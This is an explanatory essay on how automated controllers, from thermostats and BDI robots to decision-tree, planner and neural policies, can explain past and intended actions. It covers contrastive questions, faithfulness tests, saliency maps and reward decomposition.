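# Explaining the actions of automated controllers, before and after a harmful failure

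## What does it mean for a controller to explain an action?

A controller is the part of a machine or software system that chooses what the system does next. Controllers operate boilers, warehouse robots and cars. Some newer ones use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These controllers browse websites, write code and run other programs. Explaining an action means answering a question about it, such as why a car braked, why a robot is about to take the longer corridor, or why a language model deleted a file. A passenger may only want reassurance, while an engineer wants to find a fault. After an accident, an investigator wants to know what caused the harm and whether the system could have done something safer.

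Computer scientists worked on automatic explanation in the 1980s for expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules. The subject revived in the 2010s as explainable artificial intelligence. Researchers have never agreed on one meaning of "explanation", and an answer that is true in one sense of the word can mislead someone who meant another.

### The control loop

Every controller works in a loop. Sensors deliver an observation, and the controller uses it to estimate the state, meaning the facts about the system and its surroundings that affect what happens next. The controller then chooses an action, the action changes the world, and the sensors deliver a new observation.

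A thermostat might switch the boiler on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and leave it as it was in between. At 20 degrees, the action depends on whether the boiler is already running, so the state includes more than the observed temperature. The thermostat's rule, which assigns an action to every state, is its policy. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, similarly define a car's controller as a function that maps every sensed environment to one of a finite set of actions, such as "turn right". Their definition doesn't specify whether a person or a learning algorithm built the function, or how the function works inside, which is where most of the difficulty with explanation starts.

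A planner works out what to do when it needs to act. A warehouse robot with a planner has a map, a goal (a state to reach, such as being at the packing station) and constraints, which are conditions no plan may break, such as staying a metre clear of people. It searches through sequences of moves, discards those that break a constraint and carries out the remaining one that scores best. The rejected sequences exist as data, at least briefly. A neural policy is a network whose many internal numbers are adjusted during training until it turns camera images into suitable steering commands. The goal shaped the training, but the running network need not contain anything a reader could identify as the goal.

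A language-model agent reads text (its instructions, the output of its last command) and writes text, some of which another program executes as a command. The instructions often state the agent's goal and constraints in plain words, but nothing guarantees that these determine the command it writes. Many agents also write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This passage looks like an explanation of the action, but whether it is one is disputed.

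A trace is the stored record of what a controller observed, inferred, considered and did. For the thermostat, a log of temperatures and switching events is enough. A planner's trace can also include the plans it rejected. Even if a neural policy's trace includes every internal number, a human reader may learn almost nothing from it.

### Causes, reasons, justifications and policies

Suppose an automated delivery van is travelling at 40 km/h along a street when a person steps out from behind a parked lorry, and the van brakes hard. Someone asks why it braked. The answers below can all be true at once.

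| Kind of explanation | Answer | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | The sensors reported an object 20 metres ahead, the tracking software placed it in the van's path, the time to collision came out at 1.8 seconds, and below 2 seconds a rule sends the full-brake command. | A rerun without the object in the sensor data still ends in braking. |
| Reasons | The van had the goal of reaching the depot and the constraint of hitting nobody, and its state estimate contained a person stepping into the road. | The stored state estimate contains no person. |
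| Justification | Braking was right, because a person was in the road and the van had room to stop. | Nobody was there, or braking made matters worse. |
| Description of the policy | The van brakes fully whenever the estimated time to collision falls below 2 seconds. | On another day the estimate was lower and the van drove on. |

If the object were instead a drifting sheet of plastic that the tracking software mistook for a person, the causal account and the reasons would still hold, because the state estimate did contain a person, even though it was wrong. The justification would fail unless it claimed only that braking was right given the sensor data. The reverse case, in which the justification is sound but the causes are unreliable, is more worrying. A neural policy might brake at the right moment because of the lorry's shadow, and could then fail to brake on a cloudy day. *Explanation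 in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, makes the same distinction. A justification tells why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it, so a manufacturer that gives an investigator only a justification has not answered a question about causes.

Causes and reasons are harder to keep apart. We ordinarily say that people have reasons for choosing a book, but only causes for falling over. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller reviews at length, holds that giving a reason credits the actor with an intention and with beliefs and desires it acted on. A planner has these in a fairly minimal sense, since its goal and state estimate are stored values that enter the computation. Anyone with the trace can therefore check the statement that the robot took the long corridor because its map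 had the short one marked as blocked.

A neural policy has no such values to look up, but people still attribute a purpose to it. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the viewers described intentions and emotions. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports a similar habit towards self-driving cars. That people see a purpose is therefore weak evidence that the controller has one. The same literature suggests a better test, which is whether the supposed purpose continues to guide behavior when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at a wall. If a van was trying to reach the depot, it should also look for another route when its road is blocked, and an engineer can check whether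 it does.

A description of the policy applies to every occasion. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a review of 105 studies, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) class it as explanation of a model, which covers what the model can and cannot do. They distinguish this from explanation of behaviour, which covers particular actions at particular moments. An investigator usually needs both, because the two-second rule does not explain why the estimate was 1.8 seconds on that street, and knowing that estimate is not enough to predict what the van will do tomorrow.

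### Instead of what?

The question "Why did you brake?" is incomplete because it doesn't name an alternative to braking. Miller concludes from the research that people who ask why something happened mean why it happened instead of something else, even when they don't say what else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door shut, but a bad one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained that just as well.

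The van's case has the same structure. The person in the road explains why it braked instead of continuing, but not why it braked instead of swerving, because the person was equally a reason to swerve. The explanation must be a factor that led to braking rather than swerving, such as a cyclist in the next lane, a planner that penalised sharp steering more than hard braking, or a controller with no swerving manoeuvre. (Whether a swerve was available, and in what sense, is a separate question.) The foil may also be a different time. The van braked when it did and not a second earlier because the lorry hid the person until then. After a collision, this contrast could well matter most.

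A foil is an alternative put in place of the actual outcome. It is easy to confuse with a counterfactual, which states what would have happened had something been different. The counterfactual behind a causal claim removes the cause, as in "if no person had been in the road, the van would have driven on."

Contrast makes explaining easier, because the answer only has to cover the difference between fact and foil, not every cause of the fact. But the explainer has to identify the foil, either by asking what the person expected or by guessing. Reading "why did you brake?" as "why did you brake rather than not brake?" does not help much, since on Lipton's analysis a full answer would still list every cause. Most of the computing research that Miller surveyed accepted contrastive questions without working out the difference between the two cases, so the listener has to do it.

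Van Bouwel and Weber think that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, these questions are about a plain fact, and answering them requires an unbroken causal chain over time. They associate such questions with curiosity, but an accident report seems a better example, because its readers need the whole chain before they know which contrasts to ask about.

### Faithful and plausible explanations, and who gives them

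An explanation can answer the right question and still be false. The standard terms for describing this come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one.

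Even if users do better with explanations than without, the explanations may still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

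*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites one such test, in which someone scrambles the model's internal numbers. Some explanation methods still give the same output afterwards, so they cannot be explaining the model. Another common test is to delete the input that the explanation names and see whether the behaviour changes. For the van, that means rerunning the controller on the recorded data without the person.

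Jacovi and Goldberg found that such tests rest on three assumptions: models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, and parts of the input contribute independently, some more than others. None of these is safe to rely on. A lookup table and a formula can issue identical commands, so the first assumption is not true of controllers in general. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that a language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, that removing a comma can change its answer, and that it may answer from its training even when the relevant words have been deleted. A failed deletion test therefore leaves it unclear whether the explanation was false or the test was flawed.

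Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be faithful everywhere, and proposed grading faithfulness by task and by kind of input. Later evidence fits this proposal. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted another's behaviour with and without the second model's own explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so they carried information about behaviour but left most of the errors uncorrected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests may capture different aspects of it.

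Who or what gives an explanation affects how far people can rely on it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a Dagstuhl seminar report, allows for explanations from the system itself, another system or a human expert. A planner that prints the values it used has direct access to its own computation. A language model explaining its last answer may not have that access. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, without access to the process behind either. A separate program can read the trace, but it relies on its own model of the controller, which may be wrong. Some such programs don't aim for accuracy and instead produce what *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) calls "rationalisations", the explanations a person might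 give in a similar situation, regardless of what caused the controller's choice. A human investigator can compare sources and rerun the software, but only with the information kept in the trace.

Not everyone puts faithfulness first. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better if the purpose is to win a user's trust. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who relies on a program's explanation of why it rates a defendant likely to reoffend. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. For anyone investigating a harmful failure, Jacovi and Goldberg's view is clearly the better one.

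### Past and intended actions

An explanation of a past action can be checked against the controller's trace. If it cites a person 20 metres ahead and the trace contains no such object at that moment, the explanation is wrong. Finding the object in the trace does not confirm the explanation, though, because the object may have played no part in the choice.

An explanation of an intended action, one that the controller has selected but not yet carried out, can be checked against what happens next. "The van will stop at the junction because the light is red" can be checked within seconds, but not conclusively. If the van drives through, the statement may have been false, or the light may have turned green. If the van stops, it may have stopped for another reason. An explanation of an intention is therefore much easier to check if it includes the conditions under which the plan would change.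 It also requires a different method. Blumreiter and colleagues note that a simple tree of events and their possible causes can explain a current or past state but cannot predict. For prediction, they turn to a model of the system and its surroundings that a computer can run forward.

For the Dagstuhl seminar, Greenyer and colleagues set the goal that cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, should explain their past, current and future behaviour to users, engineers, lawyers and insurers. A working group at the seminar proposed that a representation of some information explains a thing to a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand the thing. A system is explainable to a group by some means if those means can produce such a representation. The working group's example is a navigation system that leaves the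 motorway and rejoins it at the next junction. The log of traffic messages, which reports an accident on the skipped stretch, explains this perfectly to an engineer, but a driver needs a symbol on the map or a short sentence.

Beyer and colleagues require an explanation of behaviour to give the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped the behaviour. They define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime", where runtime extends from the moment of action to a forensic analysis afterwards. This is stricter than the Dagstuhl wording in two ways. First, the system must produce the explanation autonomously, though it may use an added software component to do so. A human expert's report can therefore make a system explainable but not self-explainable. Second, a ranking of influential inputs or a bare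 log does not count as an explanation, even if an engineer could learn a lot from it.

The newer definition is less demanding about the period that explanations must cover. Beyer and colleagues grade systems from Level 0 to Level 5, and only Level 5 requires explanations of all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour, which was roughly the starting point of the Dagstuhl goal. They collected 105 studies up to April 2025. Even on a generous reading, only 24 met their definition of self-explainability, and no approach got past Level 2, where a system recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Neither definition includes a test of whether the cause given in an explanation was the real one. In the review, faithfulness appears only among the measures that individual studies chose, and the reviewers found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations.

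## How can a controller explain an action it has already taken?

An explanation of a past action can draw only on the program, its inputs and any surviving records of the computation. How well these explain the action depends mostly on how engineers built the controller. Some programs store beliefs and goals under those names, so answering a question mostly means looking up the right entries. Other controllers are tables with hundreds of thousands of rows, or planners whose internal records don't answer the user's question. For a neural policy, it is fairly easy to produce an explanation but hard to check whether it is true.

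### Following the trace from an action to a belief

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that choose actions in roughly the terms people use to explain their own choices. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, along with partly completed plans for reaching them. A programmer writes the plans in advance, each with a trigger (an event such as a new belief or goal), a guard (a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs and goals) and a list of steps.

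Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype that answers why-questions about agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. While the agent runs, the prototype logs the events that a later answer might need, including new beliefs and goals, guards that were true, the plans that could apply, the plan the agent picked and the actions it carried out. Saving the agent's complete state at every step would slow it down considerably, and the logged changes are enough to reconstruct the state at any point.

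To answer a question, the prototype then reads the log backwards. The agent performed an action because it had selected a plan that contained the action. It had selected that plan because the guard held and the trigger had occurred. The guard held because of certain beliefs, and each belief came from perception, from carrying out another plan, or from the programmer at the start. At each step, the prototype takes the most recent matching event. An agent may switch between several intentions, so the latest plan in the log may have nothing to do with the action. The prototype therefore numbers the intentions and searches only within the one that the action belongs to.

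Such a chain can run back to the start of the program, which few users want. By default, the prototype stops at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and the user can click to go further. In one tutorial program, the user can ask why a robot lifted some rubble, and then why it believed it was at position (5, 5). Koeman and colleagues also tried the prototype on a program that picks a path for an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to their users, but there had been no formal evaluation.

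These answers are faithful in a fairly strong sense, since the events in the chain are steps the program actually took. They can still leave out what the questioner wanted to know. By default, Gwendolen selects the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If two plans apply, the guard and trigger explain why the selected plan was eligible, but the agent selected it over the other only because it came first in the file.

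A sample log from a small Pi2Go robot, programmed in a different BDI language, contains a similar case. Two plans applied at the same moment, one to stop the robot because someone had pressed its switch and one to print a sensor reading. "Because someone pressed the switch" doesn't fully answer "why did you stop instead of taking a reading?", since the robot could also have taken the reading. The log lists both plans, so a better explainer could use it to answer the question. Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions to later work.

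Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, design a whole robot around this kind of trace. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from it, and which plan each event triggered. Together they form the Central Executive, which receives all of the system's information. Other components may exchange messages directly to avoid a bottleneck, but only if the Central Executive receives the same messages. The design confines neural networks to narrow jobs such as recognising objects in images.

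Their example is a wheeled rover in a store for low-level nuclear waste. It patrols waypoints and takes a radiation reading at each. It keeps its distance from the steel drums and, if it can, avoids highly radioactive areas. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, its sensors report an obstacle, so it stops heading for B and drives to waypoint C.

The operator asks why it went to C instead of B. The Explainer can retrieve the sensor report, the belief that an obstacle lay between A and B, and the resulting change of plan. It answers that there was an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. This fits the contrast in the question, because the obstacle lay on the way to B and, as far as the rover believed, not on the way to C. It would not explain why the rover chose C over some fourth waypoint, or why it didn't wait for the obstacle to move.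 (The architecture also covers instructions that the rover would refuse, which need a different procedure.)

If the image software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the answer is still an accurate report of why the rover turned away. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching a picture of the supposed obstacle so the operator can catch the mistake. But the chain of reasons ends at the sensor report, so it doesn't explain why a neural network classified those pixels as an obstacle. For a robot that relies on cameras, an engineer may need to know exactly that. The explanation would also omit the actions of any part that works entirely outside the Central Executive, such as an emergency stop with its own wiring. In 2022 the architecture was still a proposal and had not been implemented.

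### Rewriting a controller as a decision tree

Engineers can also have a synthesis program compute the controller. They supply a model of the system and a requirement, such as keeping every room within a range of temperatures, and the program works out which actions satisfy the requirement in each state. If the model is right, the controller is guaranteed to meet the requirement. However, the controller is usually an enormous table. The row for a past action lists the state and the permitted actions, but not which features of the state mattered.

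*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that turns such a table into a decision tree. Each decision node is a yes-or-no test on the state, and each leaf is an action. To explain a past action, someone takes the recorded state, follows the tests from the top and reads off the conditions that led to the leaf.

The tool builds the tree from the top down. It tries many possible tests and measures how mixed the actions are on each side of a test using entropy, −Σ *p*ᵤ log *p*ᵤ, where *p*ᵤ is the share of entries with action *u*. Entropy is zero when every entry has the same action and highest when all the actions are equally common. The tool picks the test with the lowest total entropy on its two sides, then repeats the procedure within each side until every group has one action. Machine-learning programs normally stop earlier, because a tree that fits its training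 data perfectly tends to do worse on new data. This tool does not stop early because the table already covers every state the controller handles, and a single wrong leaf could break the guarantee.

One of the examples is a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. The table has 52,488 state-action pairs for 26,244 states, an average of two permitted actions per state. A standard algorithm produces a tree with 8,648 decision nodes. Discarding all but one action per state in advance reduces this to 2,703. dtControl instead chooses between actions while it builds the tree, favouring the permitted action that is most common among the states remaining at that point in the tree. The resulting tree has 3 decision nodes. If the second room is at 20.2 degrees, for instance, the answer to the first test (whether that room is below about 20.6 degrees) is yes, and one more test leads to "turn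 on both heaters". The tree also shows that the controller needs temperature sensors in only two of the ten rooms.

For explaining a single past action, the length of one path matters more than the size of the tree. A tree with 8,648 decision nodes has at least 14 tests on its longest path, which is tedious but readable. But a path of any length only describes the policy. It contains the conditions under which the controller turns on the heaters, while the reason that doing so keeps all ten rooms in range is found in the model and the synthesis.

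The follow-up paper *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong when a tree gets very small. Its example is a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should preferably stay close behind it. The controller's table takes up 418 MB, while a tree that keeps all the permitted actions has 987 nodes, counting leaves. Reducing the choices to one action per state shrinks the tree to 3 nodes, but the car then slows to its minimum speed, which is safe but nearly useless. A tree of 11 nodes kept every permitted action by using tests derived from the equations of motion, which an expert had to supply. This tree was readable enough to reveal a bug in the original model that made the car slow down when the one in front was far away.

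The 3-node tree is a different controller from the table. If a car ran on the table and someone later used the small tree to explain why it accelerated, the tree might well prescribe braking instead. Such a tree explains past actions only if the car was running the tree, which is possible because the tool can export trees as program code. A tree that keeps every permitted action doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that accelerating was allowed. Why the car accelerated when it could also have coasted depends on whatever picks among the permitted actions. Discarding actions can also break a guarantee. If a controller must reach a target and the tool keeps an action that leads back to the same state, the system may never arrive.

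#### Merging branches

A decision tree often repeats the same series of tests on several branches. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) store such a series once and let several branches lead to it. This requires every path to apply its tests in the same order, which can make the diagram larger before merging makes it smaller. Reordering may also create impossible paths, such as one on which a temperature is at most 19 degrees but not at most 20. The method finds and deletes these paths.

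| Controller | States | Decision nodes in tree | Decision nodes in diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 493 | 476 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| Exploding blocks world (a planning puzzle) | 76,741 | 2,490 | 3,635 |
| Mutual exclusion (processes sharing a resource) | 303,427 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that the diagrams are 16% smaller than trees on average, but a few large reductions account for much of that average. Of the 25 controllers they list, the diagram was smaller than the tree for 8, the same size for 8 and larger for 9. Merging doesn't make a diagram with 72,192 tests readable. It also doesn't shorten any individual path, and the fixed order may lengthen some. Merging helps a reader see that two different situations call for the same further tests, but it adds little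 to the explanation of a particular action.

#### Giving up some performance

All the trees so far, apart from those that discard permitted actions, reproduce the controller exactly. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) allows approximate trees for Markov decision processes, which are models where each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool looks for a small tree whose value from the starting state is within ε of the best possible value. If the task is to reach a goal, for example, the value is the probability of reaching it. The tool checks the finished tree against the model and builds a more accurate one if the loss exceeds ε.

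In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. The older tool's exact tree has 33 nodes. It shrinks to 21, with no loss of performance, when states the robot never reaches and choices that make no difference are left out. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough. The robot goes up to the top edge, along it to the right, and then down. This isn't quite the best policy, because going up risks repeated slides into an obstacle that a move to the right would have avoided.

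Kinská and colleagues ran the tool on 38 benchmark problems and kept the smallest tree that 12 configurations produced for each. With no tolerance, 15 of the trees had 15 nodes or fewer. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, 30 did, and 18 of these had a single node. A single-node tree prescribes one action wherever that action is available and a random choice elsewhere.

These impressive reductions suit an overview of the policy much better than an accident investigation. The tolerance limits the loss over all runs from the starting state, so leaving out rare situations adds the least loss, and those are also where accidents tend to happen. A tolerance of 0.01 on the probability of reaching the goal allows up to ten extra failures per thousand runs. In a state that the tool left out, the tree gives the action stored at the leaf the state falls into, or a random one if that action isn't available.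 Either may be unrelated to what the original controller did there.

Sometimes a controller's choice of action makes no difference to its goal. In one benchmark, ten processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. The older tool produced a tree with 1,317 nodes, and a path through it would have appeared to give a reason for activating one process rather than another. The new tool found that every possible order of activating the processes succeeds with probability 1, so the correct explanation of the scheduler's choice is that any other process would have done as well.

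#### Controllers with memory

A basic decision tree maps the current state to an action, which is not enough if the controller also relies on what happened earlier. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze and sees only the walls next to it. Many places look the same, so the mouse's controller switches between modes as the mouse moves. Each mode has one table for choosing actions and another for deciding when to change mode. The method replaces both tables with decision trees without changing the controller's behaviour.

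Explaining why the mouse turned left requires knowing which mode the controller was in, so the trace must include the mode. The trees made the rules easy to state in a few English sentences, but Azeem and colleagues admit that these sentences were not yet an intuitive explanation. In one case, the rules were to start by moving south and later change direction to east, then north, then west, and a person had to work out that this meant going in circles.

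### Questioning a planner from outside

Even a complete trace may not be enough to answer a simple question. *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae* (Jha, Sahai and colleagues, 2018) shows this with A*, a standard route-planning algorithm, on a 50 by 50 grid. A* extends partial routes from the start and always continues with the one that has the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus a guess at the remaining cost.

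Suppose a user asks why the chosen route avoids cells X, Y and Z. The trace shows that A* considered Y and rejected it because its path cost was too high. X and Z look the same in the trace because neither became a candidate, even though X was reachable at a higher path cost and obstacles blocked the way to Z. A* is fast because it doesn't compute such differences unless it has to, so more logging can't recover them.

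Jha and colleagues therefore run the planner again on altered maps and check each time whether the route still avoids the area in question. They treat the planner as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. The result is a formula that uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine facts the user understands, such as "there is an obstacle in this cell".

The grid has 177 cells that may or may not contain an obstacle, which makes about 1.9 × 10⁵³ possible maps. That is too many to check, and any one of them could be an exception to a formula that fits all the others. The method therefore assumes that the explanation is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of the 177 cells, although nobody knows in advance which ones.

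Their worked example is easier to follow when retold with a taxi that avoids a bridge. Five facts might matter: an accident, heavy traffic, rain, roadworks and a football match. The taxi's planner actually avoids the bridge if there is an accident or heavy traffic.

1. With only an accident and rain, the taxi avoids the bridge. With only roadworks and a match, it crosses. The two inputs differ in four facts.
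2. Now mix them. With an accident, rain, roadworks and a match, the taxi avoids the bridge. This input differs from the one where the taxi crossed only in the accident and the rain.
3. Take away the rain. The taxi still avoids the bridge, and now the accident is the only difference from the run where it crossed. So the accident matters.

Each mixed run halves the number of facts that could be responsible, so about eight runs can find one relevant fact out of 177. The search then fixes that fact, first as true and then as false, and looks for others. The taxi always avoids the bridge if there is an accident, but if there isn't, the same halving identifies heavy traffic as another relevant fact. Once the method has found all the relevant facts, it picks further test runs that distinguish between the remaining candidate formulas.

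Sparsity also helps determine when the search can stop. If the outcome depends on at most *k* facts, any exception must cover at least 1/2ᵏ of all maps, because the other facts make no difference. Random sampling is then likely to find it. For a confidence level κ, the method needs 2ᵏ ln(1/(1 − κ)) samples, or ten for two relevant facts and 90% confidence. If all the samples agree, the search ends.

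The total number of runs grows in proportion to 2²ᵏ ln(*n*/(1 − κ)), where *n* is the number of facts on offer. Doubling *n* therefore increases the number of runs only slightly. Raising *k* from 2 to 10, however, increases the first factor from 16 to more than a million, so the method is practical only if the true explanation is short.

After 48 runs, which took about two minutes, the method identified obstacles in two particular cells as sufficient to keep the route away from the area around Z. A second version of the search, which changes one random fact at a time, needed 65 runs for the same question, although in theory it should need fewer than the first.

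The method's errors depend largely on the list of facts. If a relevant fact is missing, there may be no formula that fits all the runs, which at least reveals the problem, but a wrong formula could also happen to fit. Jha and colleagues consider this very unlikely in practice and recommend including every fact that could conceivably matter, since extra facts add little work. The 90% confidence level applies to maps drawn at random, in which any cell is as likely to be blocked as free, so it is not the probability that the formula is right about the streets where the taxi actually drove.

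### Explaining a learned policy

A neural policy that drives from camera images has no stored beliefs and far too many possible inputs to list in a table. It can be queried, but someone has to choose what to ask about, because users don't reason about the brightness of individual pixels. Researchers have tried several other approaches, which differ in what their explanations are about.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that mattered most for the output. They require only the stored observation and the network. One way to compute a map is to remove or blur a patch of the image and measure how much the chosen action's score drops. Another is to calculate how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. As Jha and colleagues note, methods based on such sensitivities can find only explanations in which several features all have to be present, so they would miss the taxi's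 "accident or heavy traffic". A highlighted patch also shows only which part of the image mattered, not what the network detected there. If a van brakes and the map highlights the edge of a parked lorry, the network may have responded to the person stepping out or to the lorry's shadow.

In 2020, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested whether saliency maps support the conclusions people draw from them. They used Atari games in which they could change one thing on the screen and let the trained agent play on. In the maze game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent were using it to find its way. When the researchers altered the score in several ways, the agent's play got worse to differing degrees but the maps remained similar, so the amount of highlighting was a poor guide to how much the score affected the agent's behaviour. They concluded that saliency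 maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment.

The old test of changing the supposed cause and watching the behaviour works just as well on newer methods. Another test uses a controller whose rule is already known. The temperature controller with three decision nodes depends on only two rooms, so a method that highlights any of the other eight has failed. Failing this test would be a serious flaw in a method, though passing it would not prove much about how well the method explains a large network.

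A surrogate policy is a simple program, often a decision tree, that learns to imitate the network so that users can read it instead. These trees look just like those from dtControl but come without a guarantee. Ashok and colleagues point out that earlier work on representing learned policies as trees did not preserve safety guarantees. Kinská and colleagues excluded such methods from their comparison because the methods give no control over how far the tree departs from the original.

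The usual check is to count how often the surrogate and the network choose the same action. At ten decisions per second, even 99% agreement means one disagreement every ten seconds on average, and these disagreements may well cluster in situations that were rare in training. For a particular past action, an investigator can at least check whether the surrogate gives the same action in the recorded state, though the two may have computed it in different ways. A local surrogate imitates the network only on inputs close to the recorded one. It has less behaviour to match, but its explanation can depend on which inputs count as close.

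A causal model describes the controller's surroundings rather than its network. A designer draws a diagram of which variables influence which others, and a program estimates the strength of each influence from recorded runs. In a strategy game, building a barracks leads to more soldiers, and more soldiers lead to more destroyed enemy units, which is the goal. The answer to "why did you build a barracks?" gives this chain of effects from the action to the goal. Prashan Madumal and colleagues tested such explanations in 2020 with 120 people who watched an agent play StarCraft II. The explanations helped people predict the agent's actions more than other kinds of explanation did.

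This is useful, but it doesn't show why the network acted. The diagram shows the effects of building a barracks, and the explanation assumes that the network chose the action to bring about those effects. A network that builds a barracks whenever a certain corner of the screen is empty would receive the same explanation, as long as the action usually turned out well. Under the earlier distinction between causes and justifications, the causal model gives a justification, because it explains why the action was a good idea.

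#### Splitting a value into its parts

Reward decomposition gets closer to the choice itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, numbers that score how well it is doing. Many such programs learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in a state *s*. This is the total future reward they expect if they take that action now and follow their policy afterwards. They then choose the action with the highest value. The total on its own explains very little. But the designer usually put the reward together from several parts, such as penalties for collisions, for discomfort and for delay. Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019 to learn a separate value for each part. Because expected rewards add up, so do the values:

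*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*collision(*s*, *a*) + *Q*comfort(*s*, *a*) + *Q*progress(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the delivery van has to choose between braking and swerving, and the learned values are as follows.

| | Collision | Comfort | Progress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | −20 | −5 | −3 | −28 |
| Swerve | −35 | −2 | 0 | −37 |
| Brake minus swerve | +15 | −3 | −3 | +9 |

Braking beats swerving by 9 points. It is worse for comfort and for progress, by 3 points each, but its 15-point advantage on collisions outweighs both. These differences answer the contrastive question "why did you brake instead of swerving?" and show how close the decision was. If the advantage on collisions had been less than 6 points, the van would have swerved.

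The explanation is faithful only if the van chooses its actions by comparing these totals. Many learning systems instead use one network to choose actions and a second to estimate their value, and the second may rate an action highly that the first would not take. The parts of each total must also assume the same future behaviour. If the collision value assumes that the van will drive as cautiously as possible from now on, while the progress value assumes that it will hurry, their sum doesn't describe anything the van could do. Both conditions are easy to check by reading the program and confirming that the action with the highest total is the one in the trace.

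A faithful decomposition shows only what the van had learned, which may be wrong. For example, the van may greatly overestimate the danger of swerving because it seldom swerved during training. If the correct collision value for swerving were −22 instead of −35, the total for swerving would be −24, making it better than braking by 4 points. The decomposition would still correctly explain why the van braked, but it doesn't show whether the −35 came from a cyclist in the next lane or from a lack of practice. To check the number, an engineer has to go beyond the van's own values, for instance by simulating the swerve many times from the recorded state and comparing the average penalty with the learned one.

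## How can a controller explain what it intends to do or refuses to do?

An explanation given before an action can draw only on what the controller has already computed about the next few seconds, because there is no outcome to investigate yet. What it has computed ranges from a full list of steps to nothing.

### What the controller has already decided

The warehouse robot's planner and BDI agents store their intentions as remaining steps or unfinished plans. A program can report these, and the report is faithful as long as the same data control the motors.

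A model-predictive controller replaces its plan much more often, say ten times a second. Each time, it uses a model of the vehicle to predict the results of different sequences of steering and braking commands over the next five seconds. It picks the lowest-cost sequence that breaks no constraint, carries out the first command, discards the other 49 and starts again with new sensor data. A screen can show the predicted trajectory, meaning the positions and speeds the controller expects. If the line bends around a parked lorry, a passenger can see that the van is about to pull out. The line alone doesn't explain why, but an engineer can check which constraints the chosen sequence only just satisfies. If the van would pass closer to a cyclist without the minimum-distance constraint, that constraint explains where the line runs. The forecast of the cyclist's movements is also part of the explanation,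 and it may be wrong.

A purely reactive policy turns the current observation into one action and stores nothing about the next. To find out what it would do five seconds from now, someone has to simulate its surroundings until then and run the policy at every step.

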